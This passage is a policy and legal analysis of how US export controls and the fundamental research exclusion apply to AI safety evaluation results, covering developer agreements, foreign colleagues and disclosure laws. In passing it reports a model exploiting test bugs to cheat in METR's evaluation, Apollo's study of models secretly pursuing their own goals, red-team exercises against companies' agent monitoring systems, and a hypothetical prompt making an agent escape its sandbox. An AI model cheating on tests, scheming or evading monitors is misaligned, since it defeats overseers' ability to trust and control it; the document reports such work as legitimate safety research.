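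Cyber scores are as safe to publish as biological ones. CAISI's published scores for Kimi K3, for example, do not help anyone carry out an attack. A transcript explaining how to turn an unpatched flaw into an attack that evades a computer's defenses is much more likely to count as technology for developing intrusion software.

A general-purpose AI model is probably not a controlled tool, even if it can write attacks, because its developer did not specially design it for that purpose. But some evaluators build a program around the model that finds flaws, writes attacks and launches them automatically, and that program might be a controlled tool. Letting a foreign colleague in the United States use a compiled copy would not be a deemed export, because the deemed-export rule covers source code but not compiled code. Showing the colleague the source code could require a license.

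An ordinary jailbreak prompt is probably not intrusion software. The glossary's examples of protective countermeasures are techniques that keep code running safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted area. A model's refusals of dangerous requests are a different kind of protection. A prompt that made an AI agent break out of its sandbox and copy private files would be closer to intrusion software.

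The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. If an American evaluator's model finds a flaw in a German company's web browser, the evaluator can send the company a full explanation, including how an attack would work, without a license under this control. Sending the same explanation to an evaluator in Berlin who only wants to compare models would not qualify, because that person is not responsible for fixing the browser.

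The exclusion for incident response similarly covers exchanging necessary information about a cybersecurity incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. If an AI agent broke into a foreign company's network during a test, the evaluator could tell that company's security team what had happened.

Both exclusions apply to technology, not to controlled attack tools. A separate license exception, ACE, permits many other cybersecurity exports, with limits that depend on the recipient's country and whether the recipient is a government body.

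These exclusions let a cyber evaluator tell a foreign engineer how an attack works so that the engineer can fix the flaw. The EAR have no similar exclusion for someone evaluating biological risks who needs to show a foreign engineer a dangerous answer so that the engineer can stop the model from repeating it.

### One team and four documents

An American evaluator at an AI company in California works with a British citizen and a Chinese citizen, both on US work visas. Neither has ties to a listed organization. The company keeps its test results confidential, and the technical methods in them are new, so no exclusion applies. The American wants to show both colleagues four documents.

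| Document | Step one: is it subject to the EAR? | Step two: the British colleague | Step two: the Chinese colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of scores from a biology test | No. It is not technology. | Not reached | Not reached |
| Jailbreak prompts with no scientific detail | Possibly, as information about operating the model | No license. The prompts are EAR99. | No license, for the same reason |
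| A transcript with a working method for producing a listed virus | Yes | No license. The United Kingdom is in the Australia Group. | License needed |
| An expert's corrections to a method for producing ricin | Yes | License needed | License needed |

A 2023 change eased the requirements on pathogens for the United Kingdom, and the Federal Register's *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States (AUKUS) Enhanced Trilateral* (2024) eased many others. The rule for the two toxins still applies to the British colleague.

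The company must apply for a license to show the Chinese colleague the virus transcript. Officials would ask whether the release could make a material contribution to a biological weapon and would also apply a separate review policy for China. Just Security notes that Chinese citizens have no license exception comparable to those for citizens of partner countries. Until the company has the license, the team must keep the transcript from that colleague, and the British colleague can't pass it on either.

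If someone had modified the virus for military use, the ITAR would probably apply instead. The British colleague would then need authorization from the State Department, whose policy is to deny licenses for Chinese citizens.

The company should also consider who runs the test, because a tester sees the model's answers before anyone can classify them. It could assign the Chinese colleague to other evaluations, or have an American run the risky questions and pass on only the scores. Just Security similarly recommends that companies exclude some employees from tests meant to produce weapons-related answers, but not from using the models generally.

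### No official guidance

As of late 2026, neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department appears to have issued guidance on AI safety evaluations. Bloomfield and colleagues asked both departments for it in December 2025. In July 2026, Just Security was still calling for a published framework on foreign employees' access to AI models. It objected that companies had to work out the rules from orders addressed to a single company.

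The June 2026 order to Anthropic gives little guidance on evaluation results because it does not specify when a transcript or a grading key is controlled.

Most of the detailed public analysis comes from Bloomfield, Khawam, Schnabel and the Law Reform Institute. Their reading of the definitions is careful and probably right on the main points, but it does not bind either agency.

An evaluator can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to classify a particular document or give an advisory opinion on it, and can ask the State Department to decide whether the ITAR cover it. These procedures are practical for a grading key that a company will use for years, but much less so for thousands of transcripts that a model produces in an afternoon. A company could instead submit a few typical transcripts and use the answers to sort the rest.

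## Whether AI evaluators meet the exclusion's conditions

An evaluator does not need to ask officials to classify a transcript if the fundamental research exclusion covers it. Under the EAR, the work must be research, people must ordinarily publish results of that kind, and the evaluator must be free to publish them. Most AI safety evaluations probably count as research. Evaluators regularly publish their scores and conclusions, but publish full transcripts much less often. The biggest obstacle is that some of the agreements evaluators sign to get early access to a model let the developer stop publication.

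### Research or product testing

A developer tests an unreleased model partly to decide whether to sell it. Such testing closely resembles industrial development, which NSDD-189 does not count as fundamental research. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside tests help inform the company's model release decisions. Contract excerpts in the same post call the evaluator a "Supplier" that performs "Services".

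The work often has a wider purpose, though. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). Counting the model's attempts to cheat as failures, METR estimated that it could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person around 11 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. Much of the report is therefore about how to measure a model that exploits bugs in the test, a scientific question that matters well beyond one product.

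The directive's wording also helps evaluators somewhat. The White House described industrial development as work whose results are ordinarily restricted. Product testing with openly published results doesn't clearly count as either fundamental research or industrial development.

The EAR definition is more favorable because it does not mention industrial development, although some doubt remains because the Bureau of Industry and Security holds that the definition's scope never changed. The ITAR definition still refers to "basic and applied research", but it does not mention industrial development either.

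The answer probably depends on what the evaluators are trying to learn. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of whether six leading models would secretly pursue their own goals. That is research by any ordinary standard. An engineer who checks every night that a company's content filter still works is doing quality control, and would have trouble claiming the exclusion even if the company posted the results. A test of a single unreleased model falls between these two, but it is closer to the Apollo study if it uses a method that others can criticize and reuse. (The label matters very little. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes the company's work as "fundamental research", but a product test would not become research because someone called it that.)

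### How much of an evaluation people publish

Publishing the main results of safety tests has become normal. Most leading developers document their tests publicly, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which examined reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers usually release these reports, often called system cards, with the model.

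Outside evaluators have a good record as well. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 11 evaluation reports from 2025 and 2026. METR produced eight in partnership with developers and the other three, all on Chinese models, without any company's involvement. Apollo lists 13 system cards from the same two years that mention its work, although it declined to give a formal assessment for one of them, on Claude Opus 4.6.

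The government's publication record is weaker. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, but CAISI has published far fewer.

Even evaluators who publish regularly tend to withhold some details. After METR published its report on GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted: some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

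The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises withholding some details of biological tests from publication. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing high-level findings and the results of public benchmarks, sharing in-depth methods and fully specified threat models only within trusted networks, and disclosing specific model vulnerabilities and private datasets only in private.

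The exclusion applies only "to the extent" that researchers are free to publish. It is therefore most secure for results such as scores, which evaluators can usually share without it. A transcript with a working method for producing a pathogen does need the exclusion, but a responsible evaluator will never publish that material, which is a serious problem for the exclusion.

Evaluators can answer that scientists in every field publish summaries but not their notebooks. That is a good answer for ordinary transcripts. If a team is free to post 3,000 dull transcripts and doesn't bother, it has not decided to restrict them, and they probably remain excluded. But if the team decides that one transcript is too dangerous to release, the Bureau of Industry and Security rule makes any technology in it subject to the EAR from that decision onward, whatever the team's motive.

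Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that every new project starts at the most private level, and that staff must justify making it more open. This default is not quite a decision to keep results secret forever, and Apollo publishes a great deal. Still, a researcher there would find it hard to claim that a new project's results are "intended to be published" before anyone has agreed to make the project more open. An evaluator that wants the exclusion to apply from the first day would do better to start with a written plan to publish, with exceptions for dangerous details.

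### What agreements with developers allow

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without an agreement, so METR's reports on Chinese models and CAISI's recent assessments did not depend on a developer's permission. Evaluators who want an unreleased model, or a version with its safeguards removed, have to accept the developer's terms.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. One lets the evaluator use its work noncommercially for research and academic publication, as long as this reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. The evaluator must also get OpenAI's written approval before any publication or disclosure. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the evaluator creates by using them.

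These terms go well beyond the reviews that section 734.8 permits for patents and for the sponsor's own proprietary information. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but section 734.8 doesn't permit review for accuracy. The contract also treats the evaluator's own analysis as confidential. OpenAI could argue that it supplied the outputs by supplying the model, but it didn't supply that analysis.

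Whether a developer that only provides access counts as a "sponsor" is debatable. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access. If OpenAI were not a sponsor, it could not rely on the allowance for sponsors' reviews, and any power to block the paper would be a restriction. A practical official would probably treat a company that supplies the model and reviews the report as a sponsor.

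An evaluator that signs terms like OpenAI's therefore probably loses the EAR exclusion for its results until OpenAI approves them. The exclusion then applies to whatever OpenAI has approved, but this helps little during the weeks of testing, when the team most needs outside advice.

Some restrictions end without a specific approval. Another OpenAI excerpt exempts information in a noncommercial research publication if it comes from a generally available version of the model. It also ends most confidentiality duties two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. If no other restriction applies, either provision can allow a finding to qualify for the exclusion again. Results from a version without safeguards would usually have to wait longer, because the public never gets that version.

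#### METR's informal understanding

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve conclusions about risk. It also said the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

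On those facts, OpenAI's review looks close to the kind the regulation allows. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. A veto ends the exclusion even if it is never used, so the informal understanding is weak evidence that the exclusion applies. A short written amendment limiting the review to information OpenAI had supplied would be much stronger evidence.

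METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had become public. If it had repeated a test on the public version of the model after release, it would have had a good case that the exclusion covered those results.

#### METR's agreements for the Frontier Risk Report

METR got better terms for a study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as notice. It made small changes in response to their comments but was not required to, so this part of the process should not affect whether the exclusion applies.

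The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and they could leave the project silently at any point before approving the use of that information. METR's test scores for a company's internal model would presumably count as non-public information about the company, even though the company did not supply them. The redaction right is therefore wider than the check for proprietary information that the exclusion permits.

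The study's general conclusions and its findings from public models have a strong claim to the exclusion because no company could veto them. The private reports that METR wrote for each company probably did not qualify at first, because each company had to approve the release of its non-public information. The exclusion would have applied to that information only once the company had cleared it.

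#### Apollo, CAISI and the UK institute

Apollo became a public benefit corporation in 2026 and generally asks developers to pay market rates for its evaluations, but neither fact affects the exclusion. OpenAI lists Apollo's report on the o1 model among the outside evaluators' works that it reviewed for confidentiality and accuracy before publication. If Apollo's contract resembled the published excerpts, its results would have fallen outside the exclusion until OpenAI approved them. Apollo also redacts sensitive information from its own publications, and any technology it removes becomes subject to the EAR, whatever the contract allows.

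CAISI's agreements are not public. When the center signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, a NIST spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" for not releasing them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The government has since renegotiated them, and in May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement mentions testing in classified environments but not what a developer may review or withhold.

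Unlike staff at METR and Apollo, CAISI's staff are federal employees, so their agency can review their papers without losing the exclusion. It is less clear whether the exclusion still applies if an agreement gives a developer a veto over publication. The government could argue that consulting the developer is part of the agency's own review system. This seems reasonable if an official makes the final decision, but not if the company does, because the allowance for agency review covers an agency's control over its own scientists. In either case, the exclusion would not protect technology that CAISI has decided to keep secret.

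The UK AI Security Institute does not appear to have published its agreements with developers either. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has accepted a restriction that would disqualify its results from the exclusion, so any conclusion about those results has to be conditional.

### Checking notes at the exit of a secured facility

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. METR (2026) later reported a similar three-week exercise that it ran at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Apollo Research has argued that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

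Suppose a developer takes this further and lets an evaluator test its newest model only in an isolated room, without a phone or internet connection. The company's security staff inspect her notes before she leaves each day. Her notes contain a sketch of the model's architecture that an engineer showed her, a transcript of an attack on the company's safeguards, and her own conclusion that the safeguards fail after long conversations. She wants to publish the conclusion and the transcript.

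If her agreement lets the staff remove only proprietary information that the company gave her, they can hold back the sketch but must let her take the conclusion, even if it embarrasses the company. This is a physical version of the review that section 734.8 allows, and her own findings probably still qualify for the exclusion. The transcript is a harder case if it quotes secret instructions that the company wrote for the model. The staff could black out those lines and return the rest.

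If an agreement lets the company refuse publication for any reason, the evaluator's findings do not qualify for the exclusion until the company approves their release, because she is not free to publish them. This is true even if the company always approves. A power to withhold only "sensitive" or "dangerous" findings has the same effect on any findings it could cover. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but preventing the release of a dangerous method is not the same as protecting the company's proprietary information.

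A short delay causes less trouble. Security staff may not understand the notes and may have to keep them for a day or two until an engineer can review them. The allowance for proprietary information sets no time limit, so a brief hold to check for such information should be harmless. But if the company can keep the notes indefinitely while it considers them, the hold has the same effect as a refusal.

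The parties should also agree on what the evaluator may say from memory. If the company keeps all the paper but leaves her free to describe her findings, she can still publish them, and they can still qualify for the exclusion. If a separate confidentiality agreement covers everything she learns in the room, the exclusion won't apply, even if she is allowed to keep her notes.

None of this affects what the evaluator sees while she is inside. If she is a foreign citizen and the architecture is controlled technology, showing her the sketch is a deemed export, even if the sketch never leaves the room. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* describes a project to develop ways of testing AI systems while the models, data or benchmarks stay confidential. This might avoid the problem, because technology she never receives has not been released to her.

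If the government runs the facility where the evaluation takes place, CAISI's own employees would keep the exclusion, but a university professor working there on a government contract would lose it for as long as officials could stop the professor from publishing.

### Four evaluators compared

Suppose four teams test the same unreleased model and get the same result, which contains information that the regulations would control. The teams are a group at an accredited American university, an American nonprofit, the developer's safety staff and a British government institute. Each wants to show the result to a foreign colleague before publication. The table covers the case where the university and the nonprofit have kept their freedom to publish and intend to publish this result.

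| Evaluator | Under the EAR | Under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| US university group | Excluded. Fairly certain. | Probably excluded. Less certain, because the rule may cover only published results. |
| US nonprofit | Excluded. Fairly certain. | Not excluded before publication. Nearly certain. |
| Developer's own staff | Not excluded until the company commits itself to publishing the result. Fairly certain. | Not excluded before publication. Nearly certain. |
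| Foreign government institute | Possibly excluded if it is free to publish and intends to. Uncertain. | Not excluded before publication, if the result is subject to the ITAR. Nearly certain. |

The university and the nonprofit would lose their advantage under the EAR if they signed an agreement like OpenAI's, because their results would be subject to the EAR until the developer approved them. A university would also lose the ITAR exclusion. The remaining doubt about their EAR position is whether a particular test is research or routine product checking.

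The developer's staff are in a weaker position because their employer normally decides what they may publish. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a company's confidential test results generally would not qualify. Regularly issuing system cards helps only a little, since the company still chooses what goes into each one. But if the company promises to publish a particular study, including any unwelcome results, and keeps the promise, its staff can probably discuss the drafts with foreign colleagues from the date of the promise. It remains doubtful whether the exclusion covers anything the company reserves the right to cut.

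The British institute is the hardest case because it is not always clear whether the EAR apply. The regulations cover American technology even when it is abroad. If a model running on a server in California sends a controlled method to a tester in London, the method has left the United States, and the developer is probably the exporter. But an analysis that a British scientist writes in London from independent knowledge may not be subject to the EAR.

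If the EAR do apply, the institute can invoke the exclusion, which has no geographical limit. But the allowance for agency review covers only US federal agencies. A British official who needs a ministry's permission to publish would have to argue that the institute and the ministry are a single employer, and that the results qualify once that employer has committed to publishing them. That argument is plausible, but the regulation does not address it.

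The uncertainty often makes no difference to British staff, since most biological technology can go to the United Kingdom without a license. It matters more for a colleague from Singapore at the institute, because the EAR also cover some releases of American technology abroad to citizens of third countries.

In 2024 the British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and sent the results to its American counterpart, MeriTalk reported. Sending results from London to Washington is not an export from the United States, although British export law may apply. Once the results arrive, the EAR cover any technology in them unless an exclusion applies, so an American official has to check whether one does before forwarding them to a foreign colleague.

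When teams from different institutions work together, one team's promise to a developer can affect the others. If a professor joins a nonprofit's project and agrees to the developer's veto over the joint paper, the professor's results from that project also lose the exclusion. The professor should read the nonprofit's agreement with the developer before sharing a draft abroad.

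## Arguments and proposals on keeping evaluation results open

An evaluation's legal status depends heavily on contracts, so developers and evaluators have considerable choice about how open their results are. The government has more choice because it can rewrite the regulations. People disagree about how to use that freedom.

### The argument for openness

The case for openness starts from the need to check safety claims. When a developer tests its own model, concludes that it is safe enough and sells it, outsiders who can't see how the test worked have to take the developer's word for it. California's legislature found in its 2025 AI transparency law that not all developers were reporting consistently enough to protect the public (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

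A private check of evaluation results is only as reliable as the body that makes it, though it could still be useful, as bank examiners' work with confidential files is. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and agrees with critics that the center is currently too politicized to be a credible regulator. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, even members of Congress had to ask for the evidence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four of them asked the Commerce Department to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and identify who had prepared them.

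Supporters of openness add that it usually has little downside, because most results contain nothing that the regulations control. This is true, and evaluators can usually remove the few controlled pages from a report, but removing them makes the most alarming findings the hardest to check. If evaluators report that a model produced a working method but omit the method, readers have to trust them.

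Openness also lets foreign experts contribute. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science* that exposed weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences and helped fix them. Its authors worked at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A company could instead get licenses for the foreigners it wants to consult, but it would have to know who they were, while publication also reaches experts it would not have thought to ask.

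The last premise is that secrecy spreads beyond its purpose. Defense contractors passed publication restrictions on to universities doing open research, and the June order cut off Canadians because of a concern about foreign military intelligence. These examples are somewhat one-sided, since the public rarely hears about secrecy that worked, but they show a tendency. That is enough reason to require anyone who wants a restriction to explain it.

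### The argument for control

An attacker's main problem is often knowing which approach to try. If testers try five ways around a model's safeguards and report that one works, they have saved every reader the other four attempts. Defenders need the same information, but the people who can fix a particular model are few, and the evaluator can usually tell them privately. (The EAR make room for this in cybersecurity by excluding vulnerability disclosure from one of their controls.)

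Publication also cannot be undone. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* after a newspaper printed the bomb design. Where the danger is uncertain, this is a good reason to wait, because an evaluator can still publish later. But waiting can also do irreversible harm. If evaluators find that a model gives dangerous medical advice and say nothing, some of its users may be hurt in the meantime.

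Supporters of control point out that the models keep improving. Bloomfield and colleagues report that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. A transcript with a gap in its method may be harmless today but dangerous once a better model can fill the gap. But someone with the better model may not need the transcript, so improving capabilities also shorten the time for which hiding such findings helps.

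The remaining premise is that it is easier to relax an early closed default than to close an open one later. This is plainly true of a single document but much less convincing for a general rule. Researchers spent years in court before the government loosened its controls on encryption code, and in 2007 universities still faced the same publication restrictions they had complained about in 2003. The Commerce Department, meanwhile, closed off two widely used models in an afternoon with one letter. Because the government can restrict unpublished material very quickly if it has to, it has less need to do so early.

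The argument for control therefore justifies withholding particular findings, and sometimes delaying others until someone has reviewed them, but not keeping whole evaluations closed by default.

### Prepublication review of AI research

Some researchers want much broader control because they fear AI far more capable than today's. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China. They believe developers are not on track to make superintelligent AI safe before building it, and that a failure could kill everyone. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction far exceeds the risk governments accept from nuclear power.

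The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a limit on computing alone would gradually stop working. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence or would help someone evade the agreement. Its proponents admit that the plan would forgo useful technology, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

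*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on AI research. One is prepublication review, in which researchers at organizations likely to do banned work would submit their results for officials to check before release, perhaps with automated tools. Scher cites the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons data and patent applications as precedents.

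The conclusion is reasonable if one accepts the premise about extinction. A new training method, like a bomb design, can't be recalled after publication. However, a review covers only the work that people submit. Scher cites an analysis of two leading models which found that around half of the innovations behind them needed less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. Someone with that much equipment could develop a method and post it without submitting it for review. Scher also says such measures carry a major risk of suppressing legitimate research if officials lack adequate safeguards.

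Scher wants outside evaluators to keep testing models, because an unexplained jump in ability could reveal that someone was breaking the agreement. Safety evaluations are not the agreement's main target, but reviewers might treat some reports as capability research because they explain how testers got better performance out of a model. Scher leaves it to others to decide where safety evaluation ends and capability research begins.

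Under current rules, compulsory review would suspend the exclusion for each paper until reviewers cleared it, because the researchers would not be free to publish before then. Congress could authorize compulsory review without violating NSDD-189, which makes an exception for statutes, but the First Amendment would be a serious obstacle. A voluntary system like the one for cryptography papers in 1981 would be much easier to defend, and the EAR already allow for one.

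### Whether results will drift into controlled status

Even without a new law, evaluation results that are open today might gradually become controlled. This could mean that they lose the exclusion but still need no license, as most would; that they need a license to be shared with some foreigners; or that they are kept secret from everyone. These outcomes have different causes and likely effects.

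Drift away from openness is easiest to document when it happens through contracts, because at least some of OpenAI's agreements have let it veto publication. But the trend is not uniform, since none of the four large developers covered in METR's 2026 report could veto the report. Respected evaluators have some bargaining power as long as developers want them to vouch for their models.

Drift by government participation mostly leads to other kinds of secrecy. Officials can classify the results of an agency's test, designate them controlled unclassified information, or simply not publish them. This has probably already reduced what the public learns about leading American models. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House to exempt sensitive technical data that companies share with CAISI from freedom of information requests. If agencies follow this advice, the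 public could learn even less. Lehane argued that the exemption would encourage companies to cooperate, which is plausible, but it would also make the government's conclusions harder to check.

A license order can leave reports unrestricted and still stop foreign evaluators from testing a model, as the June order did. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a wider shift from controlling AI models and hardware to controlling who may use them. The members of Congress asked whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters, and whether any general rule would go through public comment. Public comment would at least give evaluators a chance to ask for an exemption.

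A letter aimed at a written report would be legally weaker. According to Rasser, a customer who sued over the June order pointed out that one emergency-powers statute excludes informational materials. A report fits that description better than a running model does. But the Commerce Department relied on a different statute in June, so the argument may not help.

Researchers can end the exclusion for a transcript without any official's involvement, simply by deciding to keep it confidential. As models improve, responsible evaluators will probably withhold more. This may be the main way dangerous material loses the exclusion, and it is also the least objectionable, because the evaluators didn't want that material to circulate anyway. The loss causes trouble mainly when they need a foreign colleague's help to understand what they have found.

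The prediction is therefore probably right about grading keys, detailed jailbreaks and transcripts containing dangerous methods, but probably wrong about headline scores and general conclusions. Few people have a good reason to hide those, and some developers now have a legal duty to summarize them.

### What the disclosure laws make public

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. When they release a new model, these companies must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risks include a model giving expert-level help with biological weapons. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

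The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's publication duties and redaction rules almost word for word. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

In the European Union, the AI Act imposes safety duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can meet those duties by following the safety chapter of a code of practice, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Signing is optional, and providers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI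 Safety Security* (2025), requires providers to disclose far more detail than either state does, but mostly to officials.

| Rules | What the developer must publish | What goes only to officials | What the developer may leave out in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Its safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results for each new model | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, and reports of serious incidents | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break another law |
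| New York, from 2027 | The same | The same | The same |
| EU code, for signatories | Summaries of its framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full model report, including all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

None of these rules requires a developer to publish a transcript, a prompt or a grading key. They protect the kind of result that was already least likely to be controlled. The state laws also require a developer to publish results only when it releases a model, and giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count as a release. If a company keeps a powerful model for its own use, the public gets only the company's general framework, which must explain how the company manages the risks of internal use. State officials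 receive a summary of those risks, but both states exempt the summary from their public records laws.

The redaction rules are more useful than they look, because readers at least learn that something is missing. A developer that removes information must describe what kind it was and why it had to be removed, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the full text for five years.

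The European Code of Practice gives outside evaluators more protection. For a model already on the market, a signatory must have a disclosure procedure that limits any delay in publishing their findings to 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. Under section 734.8 of the EAR, this arrangement would probably still suspend the exclusion, because the developer could delay publication for reasons other than protecting patents or its own confidential data. The exclusion would return when the delay period ended. The time limit does not cover tests before release. For those, the code says that developers should let evaluators control publication of their findings, but it also leaves existing confidentiality agreements in force, including any that let a developer veto publication.

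The code could also create an export problem for American developers. The sample outputs they send to the Commission's AI Office might include a working method for producing a pathogen, and sending that to Brussels is an export. Most biological technology can go to Belgium without a license, but unpublished methods for producing ricin can't, and the ITAR are stricter still. The code lets developers redact what "national security laws" require them to. American export controls presumably count as such laws, though the code does not mention them.

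### Guidance, exceptions and general authorizations

Bloomfield and colleagues want the Commerce and State Departments to publish guidance on AI biosecurity evaluations. The guidance would explain which licenses to use, commit the departments to deciding applications by a fixed deadline, and confirm that honest testing does not count as helping someone build a biological weapon. The departments could do most of this quickly, without changing the regulations.

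Guidance could also clarify the exclusion, although they don't ask for that. The Commerce Department could say whether a developer that only provides access to a model counts as a sponsor, and whether evaluators can withhold one dangerous transcript without putting the exclusion in doubt for the rest of the study. But guidance can't take a technology off the control list, and a later administration could withdraw the guidance.

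They also propose a new EAR license exception and a matching ITAR exemption, so that approved organizations could work with foreign specialists without applying each time. To prevent abuse, the agencies might limit the exception to people from low-risk countries, require staff screening and security rules, and audit the organizations' records.

This would remove some license requirements, but the results would still be subject to the regulations, and a developer could still veto publication. The EAR exception might also change less than it seems to, because most friendly countries already receive listed biological technology without a license. If the exception covered only low-risk countries, it would mainly benefit specialists from places such as Singapore and Israel, which are outside the Australia Group. The ITAR exemption would matter more because even British and Canadian specialists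 now need the State Department's approval.

OpenAI's request from October 2025 is broader. Lehane asked the White House science office to have both agencies issue general authorizations for safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "and other sensitive" subjects, or confirm that companies don't need them. This was meant to let American companies work with "vetted personnel" without a long licensing process. Lehane did not specify who would do the vetting, which nationalities would qualify or what records a company would have to keep. The conditions that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest would supply most of those details. Without similar conditions, the agencies would be trusting each company to decide who is safe.

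Neither proposal can fully solve the nuclear problem. Restricted Data is secret under the Atomic Energy Act, so an export authorization from the Commerce or State Department would not allow anyone to share it. Developers would still need the Energy Department to run the most sensitive tests.

Both proposals would mainly help people share results privately. A company could use a general authorization to discuss a dangerous transcript with a vetted scientist in Zurich and never publish anything about it. The discussion would improve the testing, but it would not let outsiders check the company's claims.

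### Deciding the status before work begins

An evaluator could also ask for a written decision on the status of its results before it starts testing, modeled on existing federal rules. NSDD-189 requires federal agencies to decide, before awarding funds, whether research needs classification, and the Defense Department's disclosure clause allows a written finding that a project is fundamental research.

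An agency that pays for an evaluation could make this decision now. It might state that the work is unclassified fundamental research, that the evaluator may publish, and that officials will review only for information they supplied. The evaluator could then hire foreign staff with some confidence. The decision would not be final, because NSDD-189 also requires periodic review, and an unexpected finding might lead the agency to classify later work.

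When a developer funds an evaluation, or nobody does, no agency has a duty to decide whether its results can stay open. The evaluator can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an advisory opinion, but officials can't classify an answer that the model hasn't produced. They could more usefully approve categories, with scores, test methods and general conclusions in one group and laboratory protocols for listed pathogens in another.

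The evaluator and the developer can agree in their contract, at the start, that the evaluator may publish everything except the developer's own confidential information. This would settle the most important fact about the results' status without involving the government. This proposal seems the easiest to carry out, and the parties could adopt it immediately.

### Civilian testing through CAISI

Lehane also wanted CAISI to be the "front door" through which AI companies deal with the government. Keeping most testing in a civilian, mainly unclassified body is good for openness because the center's employees can submit papers to their agency's review without losing the exclusion, and officials don't have to clear every finding through an intelligence agency. But a civilian agency can withhold results as easily as a military one. Lehane suggested annual reports on the center's activities, but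 outsiders would learn much less from these than from a report on each model.

Lehane's letter also proposed that companies working with CAISI receive protection from state laws on the security and safety of advanced models. Depending on how Congress wrote that protection, it could cancel the disclosure duties in California and New York. Companies would then find it easier to test their models and have less obligation to tell the public what they found.

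Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent review agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would have 30 days to review a new model before release, and in an emergency it could check a specific claim within 72 hours. It would have to publish unclassified findings, and its leaders would serve fixed terms so that a president couldn't easily replace them over an unwelcome result.

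The duty to publish is the most valuable part for openness because it prevents the agency from staying silent. It would not automatically protect the outside evaluators the agency accredits, because their contracts might let officials block a paper. Congress could prevent this by limiting the officials' review to classified information and information the developer supplied in confidence.

Published findings might also help the government and developers agree on what counts as dangerous. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, they had no shared standard during the June dispute for how severe a jailbreak must be to cause alarm, and a person familiar with the matter thought such a standard might have prevented the export controls. The obstacle is money, since CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, according to Axios, which cites an Institute for Progress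 estimate that it needs $84 million a year.

### Reports with a public part and a restricted annex

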